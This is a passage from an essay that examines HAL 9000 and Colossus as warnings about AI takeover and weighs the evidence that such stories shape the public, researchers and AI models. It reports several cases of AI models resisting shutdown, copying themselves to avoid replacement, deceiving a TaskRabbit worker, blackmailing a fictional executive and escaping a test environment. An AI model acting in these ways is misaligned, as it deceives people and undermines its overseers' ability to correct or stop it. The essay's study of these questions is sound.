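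Colossus, which the post does not discuss, supports this reasoning better than either example, because its killings help it keep the control it needs to prevent war. HAL's refusal to open the doors fits skluug's description, but its pleading does not, and Kubrick said HAL was having an emotional crisis. The defence also passes over the fact that the *Terminator* films mostly show people fighting robots on roughly equal terms. skluug concedes that this leaves out superintelligence, against which people might have no chance.

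Other sceptics go further than Javorsky and doubt that AI would try to survive at all. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun argued this in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), with HAL among their examples. They argued that animals want to survive because natural selection removed the ones that didn't. Intelligence also helped our primate ancestors dominate one another, so people assume that intelligence and ambition go together. AI systems did not evolve this way, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

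In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will eventually match humans in every domain, but he expects that "we will still be their boss". He compares the relationship to that of a supervisor and a doctoral student. Forbin also had authority over Colossus, but he lost it when he needed the machine to obey an order it had reason to refuse.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry applies the evolutionary argument to HAL in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, a 2026 Human Progress essay. A chess program's goal is to win, yet it never resists being switched off one move before checkmate, because that goal covers only the game it is playing. Boudry says designers should give every AI system similarly limited goals that apply only while it is running and always give way to new instructions. They could also add a rule that reduces the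 system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown.

The rule works in theory. In the earlier example, a system that scored zero for resisting would accept shutdown, because it could still expect 40 points. But developers shape a model's behaviour through training and cannot simply write in its goals. Even a direct instruction did not always stop o3 from resisting shutdown. Boudry also calls it obviously foolish to build an AI system that resists its makers, but the makers of Colossus gave up the off switch on purpose.

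Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, questions the idea of instrumental goals in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). She points out that someone you send for coffee does not start gathering all the world's resources or making sure that nobody can stop them. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, defends the idea in the same article. Mitchell is right about the person fetching coffee, but they also care about other people, the law and getting home for dinner. The argument about instrumental goals concerns a system in which such concerns are missing or too weak.

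Hinton has weaker support for his claim that chatbots "want to survive like we do". He had told a London audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid replacement. Quanta Magazine traces the story to tests by Apollo Research, which instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and told it that nothing else mattered. An email in the test explained how it could copy itself. The chatbot could easily protect its assigned goal by copying itself, so the test fits the argument about instrumental goals and gives no reason to think the chatbot feared anything.

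Fluent language makes it easy to suppose that a system has feelings. Mitchell points out that nobody expects Sora, which generates videos, to worry about being switched off before it finishes one. LeCun made a related point in a lecture, saying that systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). A system can be very capable and still have no feelings, so HAL's gentle voice would be a poor guide to whether it has any.

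Mitchell and Boudry both reject the idea that AI systems fear death as HAL does, but they accept that a system without feelings could still do harm. Mitchell warns that systems with access to a bank account could do catastrophic damage "even if they're just role-playing", and Boudry agrees that today's agents should not have unrestricted access to email and money.

### Who gains from takeover stories

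Heffernan argues that talk of rogue machines protects the AI industry by drawing attention away from harms it is already causing, including surveillance, biased data, disinformation and environmental damage. In 2023, for example, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public warning about extinction by AI. Heffernan thinks some executives may be cynical, and that the sincere ones are displacing guilt: they fear a machine that will treat people as industry has treated nature. It is hard to test whether guilt is what motivates them.

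There is better evidence that frightening stories can make a product look impressive. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had claimed to have a vision impairment to persuade a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The historian Yuval Noah Harari retold the story on television as a sign that AI can manipulate people. Quanta Magazine checked the transcripts and found that the researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it an account and a false name, and reminded it of the plan when it lost track. The model did invent the excuse, but OpenAI's published version left out the human help. The magazine suggests that companies tolerate such stories because they are excellent advertising.

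LeCun has accused AI executives of having "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell", according to Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026). He was talking about forecasts of job losses, but the same motive could apply to warnings of takeover. LeCun also chairs an AI company that is betting on a different technology, so he is not neutral either.

Computer companies have sometimes disagreed about whether such stories are good publicity. IBM distanced itself from HAL's failure, while Control Data reportedly welcomed having its name on screen in *Colossus*.

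A commercial motive is a reason to check a warning, but it does not prove the warning false. Turing and Good had no AI products to sell when they gave theirs. Heffernan separately argues that the source of their fears "is fiction not science". Turing cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* in 1950, and in 1951 wrote that we should expect machines to take control in the way Butler describes. Butler's characters destroy their machines because they fear the machines will evolve, but he later said he had meant their reasoning as an example of a bad analogy. Good recommended taking science fiction seriously.

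The quotations do not support so strong a claim. Before Turing mentions Butler in the 1951 passage, he says that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. These reasons are speculative, but they do not depend on Butler's novel. Heffernan quotes Good only from his conclusion onwards, leaving out his reasoning about machines that design better machines. Good's remark about science fiction comes after that reasoning and adds nothing to it. Good could still be wrong, for instance if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. Heffernan is right that neither man had experimental evidence, but fiction may have interested them in the question without determining their answer.

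Stories of AI takeover could distract people from other problems whether or not they created the fear of it. Scholars interviewed for Chubb, Reed and Cowling's *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) worried that stories of superintelligence, while important, may distract from more pressing issues. The concern is reasonable, but interviews cannot establish how much attention the stories take from anything else. *Colossus* seems unlikely to distract viewers from surveillance, since it shows a computer watching its own designer day and night.

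### How well the criticisms fit each film

| Criticism | HAL | Colossus |
|---|---|---|
| The story is not evidence | Fits: one invented malfunction, with a disputed cause | Fits: one invented machine that wins every contest |
| The computer is a metaphor | Partly fits: Kubrick also meant it as a forecast | Partly fits: it resembles a dictator, but people visibly hand it power |
| The machine has human feelings | Fits well: it pleads and says it is afraid | Fits poorly: it is cold, apart from its boast |
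| The story serves the industry | Fits poorly: IBM wanted its name kept out | Partly fits: Control Data wanted its name on screen |

HAL's last scene misleads viewers about AI risk more than any other part of either film. HAL pleads as it is shut down, which encourages viewers to look for fear as the sign of danger, but a system could resist shutdown without feeling any. Colossus is less misleading. Even when it boasts that people will come to love it, it is predicting human feelings, which a machine could do without having feelings of its own. But the boast sounds like a tyrant's, and a viewer could easily conclude that Colossus is dangerous because it is proud, rather than because its makers gave it permanent control and too narrow a goal.

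The films also mislead in opposite directions about whether people can stop a dangerous machine. Bowman disconnects HAL alone and by hand, which suggests that one brave person can always reach the switch. In *Colossus* every attempt to stop the machine fails, and a viewer could conclude that resistance is pointless once such a machine is running. Each outcome follows from how easily the writers let people reach the machine.

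## How much the films have influenced the public, researchers and AI models

The films can only warn or mislead people who know them. Their fame is fairly easy to measure from ticket sales and mentions, but their influence is much harder to establish because it depends on what people would have believed if the films had never existed.

### Audiences then and now

*2001* has earned about $148.5 million at the box office, including its many re-releases. In 2003 a jury of film professionals and critics ranked HAL thirteenth on the American Film Institute's list of the fifty greatest screen villains, nine places above the Terminator.

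*Colossus* cost about $2 million to make and drew few viewers. Universal opened it in a single New York theatre in May 1970, without publicity and under the title *The Forbin Project*. It took $7,473 in its first week. The studio withdrew it, put "Colossus" back in the title and tried again in Los Angeles in August, then on 37 screens in New York in October. By then it had earned $308,828 in the theatres tracked by the trade paper *Variety*. That figure covers some theatres for a few months, while the total for *2001* covers decades, so the two are not strictly comparable. But the total for *2001* is about 480 times as large, and no reasonable correction would close that gap.

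*Colossus* failed despite good reviews. Vincent Canby praised its humor and intelligence in *The New York Times*, and it was nominated for a Hugo, science fiction's best-known award. In 1980 *Cinefantastique* ranked it second among the films of the previous decade. Universal later planned a remake starring Will Smith but did not make it. The film still has a small, loyal following, and its admirers tend to describe it as neglected. *Strange Horizons*, for example, calls it "underrated".

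In CrimeReads' *The forgotten 1970 thriller that warned us about AI* (2 December 2026), Keith Roysdon describes watching *Colossus* for the first time in decades. Roysdon picks out a shot of a few seconds in which a boy waiting to hear the computer's announcement wears a T-shirt with the Colossus logo, which means someone is already selling souvenirs of the new ruler. Roysdon returned to the film because of the news, in particular because a researcher had resigned from Anthropic in September, warning publicly that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. In this case, worry about AI revived interest in the film, not the other way round.

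### What comes to the public's mind

HAL is famous among film critics, but few Americans named it in a 2020 survey about AI. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports the survey, which asked a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. Robots came up 554 times, while only 203 people mentioned science fiction. Of these 203, 35 named the Terminator or Skynet, 15 named *I, Robot* or its star, and 10, or about one in 200 of all respondents, named HAL or *2001*. *Colossus* does not appear among the common answers, the least frequent of which had five mentions.

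People have probably taken more from films than these numbers show. Someone who answers "robots" or "scary" may be picturing a film scene without naming it, and plenty of people would recognise HAL if asked. Another 56 respondents said that AI would take over or end the world, but did not say where they got the idea.

Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, asked about films directly. They began with focus groups of film students, computer science students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin, who watched clips from *Terminator 2*, *2001* and other works. Only one participant thought a doomsday was realistic, and that person expected it to look nothing like the films. A machine that was brilliant in one way and stupid in another would ruin the world by accident while trying to optimize some product. The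 others talked more about bias, privacy and surveillance. A few dozen volunteers on a university campus do not represent the public, but their discussions show that people can watch HAL and still separate the story from what they expect to happen.

The survey that followed, in spring 2020, had 1,222 respondents, with quotas to match the American population in age, education and gender. When asked to describe AI in one word, 36.7% thought of robots or androids. Another 11.0% thought of a future technology, often naming a fictional AI such as R2-D2 or HAL 9000. Nader and colleagues do not count HAL separately.

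Respondents also rated the portrayal of AI in fifteen films, series and games, not including *Colossus*. For *2001*, 43.8% called the portrayal realistic and 34.7% unrealistic, compared with 35.1% and 48.5% respectively for the *Terminator* films. Although HAL kills four of the five people on its ship, only 19.0% considered the portrayal in *2001* negative, while 45.5% thought it mixed good and bad. For the *Terminator* films, 34.7% considered the portrayal negative. The ratings for *2001* suggest that not everyone sees HAL as simply a hostile machine.

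### Whether films change what people believe

Nader and colleagues found that people who learn about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to expect an AI takeover, although they should be if films spread the fear of one. They did find a difference between people who thought that entertainment portrays AI realistically, of whom 24% (108 of 455) believed that AI could take over the world, and people who disagreed, of whom 19% (33 of 175) did.

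Nader and colleagues report that this relationship is statistically significant, but a gap of five percentage points between groups of that size could easily arise by chance. Even a reliable gap would leave the cause uncertain, because people who already expect a takeover are likely to find takeover films realistic. The people who trusted the films were also much more optimistic about AI's future, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that films mainly frighten their audiences.

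Brewer and colleagues have somewhat better evidence about cause, because they interviewed 1,205 of their respondents again six months later and could check whether viewing habits in March predicted a change of opinion by the autumn. How often people watched science fiction did not, on its own, predict whether their support for AI rose or fell. Following technology news predicted a rise in support, and the rise was larger among people who also watched a lot of science fiction. News coverage at the time was mostly favourable, so science fiction may have made the good news more exciting.

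This result is evidence against a strong, steady effect of science fiction in general, but much weaker evidence about HAL. The question covered everything from *Star Trek* to *The Terminator*, and a person who saw *2001* in 1968 had half a century to absorb it before the first interview, so six months would not capture an effect that old.

Brewer and colleagues summarise a 2021 experiment that tested how images and descriptions of AI affect support for it. Participants saw pictures of either menacing AIs, such as Skynet and the Marvel villain Ultron, or friendly helper robots. They also read a text that presented AI either as a source of progress or as a danger that people might unleash. Support for AI was lowest among those who saw the menacing pictures and read the warning, and highest among those who saw the friendly pictures and read the hopeful text. Film images may therefore have the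 most influence when they reinforce an argument that people are already hearing.

In another experiment, however, Obozintsev found that presenting AI as progress or as a danger made almost no difference to people's opinions of it, although participants' comments suggested that killer robots and threatening computers in entertainment had shaped their understanding of AI.

Films can also make AI seem unreal instead of warning people about it. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a study of patients' and the public's views on medical AI, quotes a participant who first got the idea of AI from Arnold Schwarzenegger's films and thought it was "a fantasy world".

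To isolate HAL's effect, researchers would have to show *2001* to some people and an unrelated film to others, then compare their views of AI immediately afterward and again months later. None of these studies did that, and finding participants who had never come across HAL or one of its many imitations would be even harder.

More recent surveys show plenty of concern about AI but do not trace its source. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* compares American opinion in 2024 and 2025. It finds that people see AI scientists less favourably than scientists in general, and that their strongest concern is unintended consequences. It does not establish whether media exposure causes these views. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The poll does not show how many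 of them had a film in mind or had seen either of these two films.

The timing casts doubt on the idea that old films are the main cause of worry about AI. In the 2020 survey by Nader and colleagues, 48.8% of respondents were optimistic about AI's future and only 19.8% were pessimistic, although HAL had been famous for fifty years. The two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them cannot establish a trend. But if Americans have become more worried since 2020, a film from 1968 cannot explain the change by itself. Powerful chatbots, real incidents and warnings from AI companies' own staff are more likely causes. The films may still affect which dangers people imagine once they start to worry.

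### HAL in computing research

Scientists advised Kubrick on *2001*, and the film became part of the culture that later computer scientists grew up with. Stephen Wolfram, who created the mathematical software Mathematica, saw it as a child and has described it as an inspiration. Such recollections are good evidence about one person but weaker evidence about the film's wider influence, because successful people are more likely to be asked for them than viewers who liked HAL and went into unrelated work.

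Jordan (2019), in *A Meta-Study and Content Analysis of Science Fiction in Computer Science Research*, replaced anecdotes with counts. Jordan searched the digital library of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers for papers containing the phrase "science fiction" and studied a random sample of 500, published between 1948 and 2017. HAL was the most frequently mentioned character by a wide margin:

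| Character or title | Papers, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| HAL 9000 | 11 |
| R2-D2, the next most common character | 3 |
| *Star Trek* | 28 |
| *2001* (the film) | 23 |
| *The Terminator* | 13 |

*Colossus* is not among the fourteen films and shows that appear in the most papers, though the last few of those appear in only three papers each. Unlike the general public, computing researchers mention *2001* more often than *The Terminator*.

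Eleven papers is still a small number, and the sample overstates HAL's prominence because it includes only papers that use the words "science fiction". HAL appears in about 2% of those papers, and presumably in a far smaller share of all computing papers. However, the search would have missed any paper that mentions HAL without using the phrase.

Researchers mostly turn to science fiction for ideas. Jordan classified 331 of the 500 papers as using it to introduce an invention or concept, or to say that one was becoming real or was still fictional. A typical author compares a new display or speech interface with something from a film. These categories cover science fiction as a whole, so they do not show how many of the eleven papers treat HAL as a danger and how many treat it as a design to copy.

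Mubin, Wadibhasme and colleagues (2019), in *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature*, come closer to answering that question. They searched another large library, the Association for Computing Machinery's, for 18 well-known fictional robots and found 121 relevant mentions in 102 papers. Most of the mentions were neutral or utopian. The researchers had expected the dark side of the stories to be useful, but it came up less than they expected. Authors often referred to a robot's voice or dialogue. This would fit HAL, whose most impressive ability is conversation, but the totals combine all the robots, so they don't show how authors use HAL in particular.

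Both counts stop in 2017, before chatbots and AI agents made HAL's behaviour an obvious comparison. They also capture only what authors chose to write down. A researcher may have entered the field because of *2001* without ever citing it, and another may mention HAL in an introduction only as decoration. The safest reading is that HAL is a shared reference among computer scientists, and that before 2018 they were more inclined to borrow from science fiction than to take warnings from it.

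### News and politics

Several people used HAL to make points about AI in 2026. Elon Musk cited it in a February podcast interview to argue against making AI lie. On 1 October, Rojas used it to explain how OpenAI's models could escape a test environment in July without any hostility towards people. Roysdon's December essay on *Colossus* also describes HAL as an AI that "really does know best", except where the human astronauts are concerned.

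Each of them started with a present-day concern and used HAL to explain it. The comparisons show that HAL is useful for explaining AI to readers, but they don't show that it led anyone to a new conclusion.

*The Terminator* is also a stronger public image of dangerous AI than HAL. Rojas writes that conversation about dangerous AI often jumps straight to the film, and CrimeReads notes that many people on social media compared recent events to Skynet. Emilia Javorsky complained about the Terminator pictures that accompanied articles on AI, and a metal skeleton is easier to use as an illustration than HAL's red light.

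There is less evidence that any film has changed a political decision. The Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence consulted policymakers, communicators and the public for a project on AI narratives. *AI-powered narrative building for facilitating public participation and engagement* reports that the project found popular stories can influence policymakers even when they are misleading, either directly or through public reaction. This is plausible, but it is a general judgment that does not link HAL to any specific law.

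Nader and colleagues give a more specific example. After New York's police acquired robotic dogs in 2020, City Council members who opposed them compared them to the killer robot dogs in "Metalhead", an episode of *Black Mirror*. The contract for the dogs ended in April 2021. The council members may well have objected without the episode, but it gave them an image that the public understood at once. Critics of AI agents could use HAL in the same way.

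### Stories in AI training data

The films may also influence AI models through what people have written about them. In a stage called pretraining, a language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, which includes plot summaries, reviews and arguments about dangerous AI. If that writing mostly shows AI systems scheming and resisting shutdown, a model continuing a conversation as "an AI assistant" may produce the same behaviour. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

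In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training four versions of a fairly small language model from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most writing about AI and unflattering references to intelligent nonhuman characters, giving HAL 9000 as an example. The last two learned from ordinary text plus millions of computer-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice. The systems behaved badly in one set of documents and well in the other.

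The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. The harmful action always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The added documents dealt with situations like those in one group of questions but not the other, which made it possible to check whether a lesson carried over to new situations. The models chose the harmful action at these rates:

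| Training text | Questions the added documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing writing about AI made the model choose the harmful action less often, which supports the idea that such writing does some damage. Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, and unlike the modest effect of adding more bad examples, it carried over to new questions.

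The harm from bad examples also looks less serious after the next stage of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. After that stage, the model trained on extra documents about harmful AI chose the harmful action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it clearly. The benefit of good examples lasted through this stage. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had learned from them chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

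These were small models answering questions with two options, so the percentages do not predict what a large AI agent would do with a real email account. The study also cannot show whether science fiction was to blame. The filter flagged about 9% of the training documents and removed nearly everything about AI, including factual writing as well as text about HAL. The added documents mixed film plots and stories with imitation news articles, lectures and research papers.

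In tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 often blackmailed a fictional executive. In 2026 the company said it believed the original source of this behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* reports. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* quotes the company's researchers as saying that the model "most likely learned" such behaviour through science fiction stories.

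To correct this, Anthropic trained models on specially written documents, including stories, imitations of ordinary web text and discussions of who Claude is. Such documents can follow a character's reasoning at greater length than a short exchange with a user easily can. The company found that stories about AI systems behaving admirably, together with documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, improved the models' behaviour. It reported that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in the test.

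Good stories could reduce blackmail whether the model first picked it up from novels, news reports, crime dramas or real accounts of office politics, so their success does not prove that science fiction was the cause. On 3 October 2026 Silicon Canals corrected an article that had presented science fiction as the proven cause, explaining that this was the researchers' preferred hypothesis. It also noted two qualifications in Anthropic's footnote: Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate below 1% rather than exactly zero, and later models' pretraining data may have included descriptions of the test, which could have helped them pass it.

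Neither line of research isolates the effect of *2001* or *Colossus*. HAL seems much more likely than Colossus to affect models because people have written so much more about it, but a model would learn about HAL mainly through that commentary. Much of it explains why HAL was wrong to kill the crew, so it could affect a model differently than the story alone would. Researchers could test HAL's influence by training two otherwise identical models, one of them without any document that mentions HAL or *2001*. Each model in the study by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip, so the experiment would be expensive, but a well-funded laboratory could afford it.
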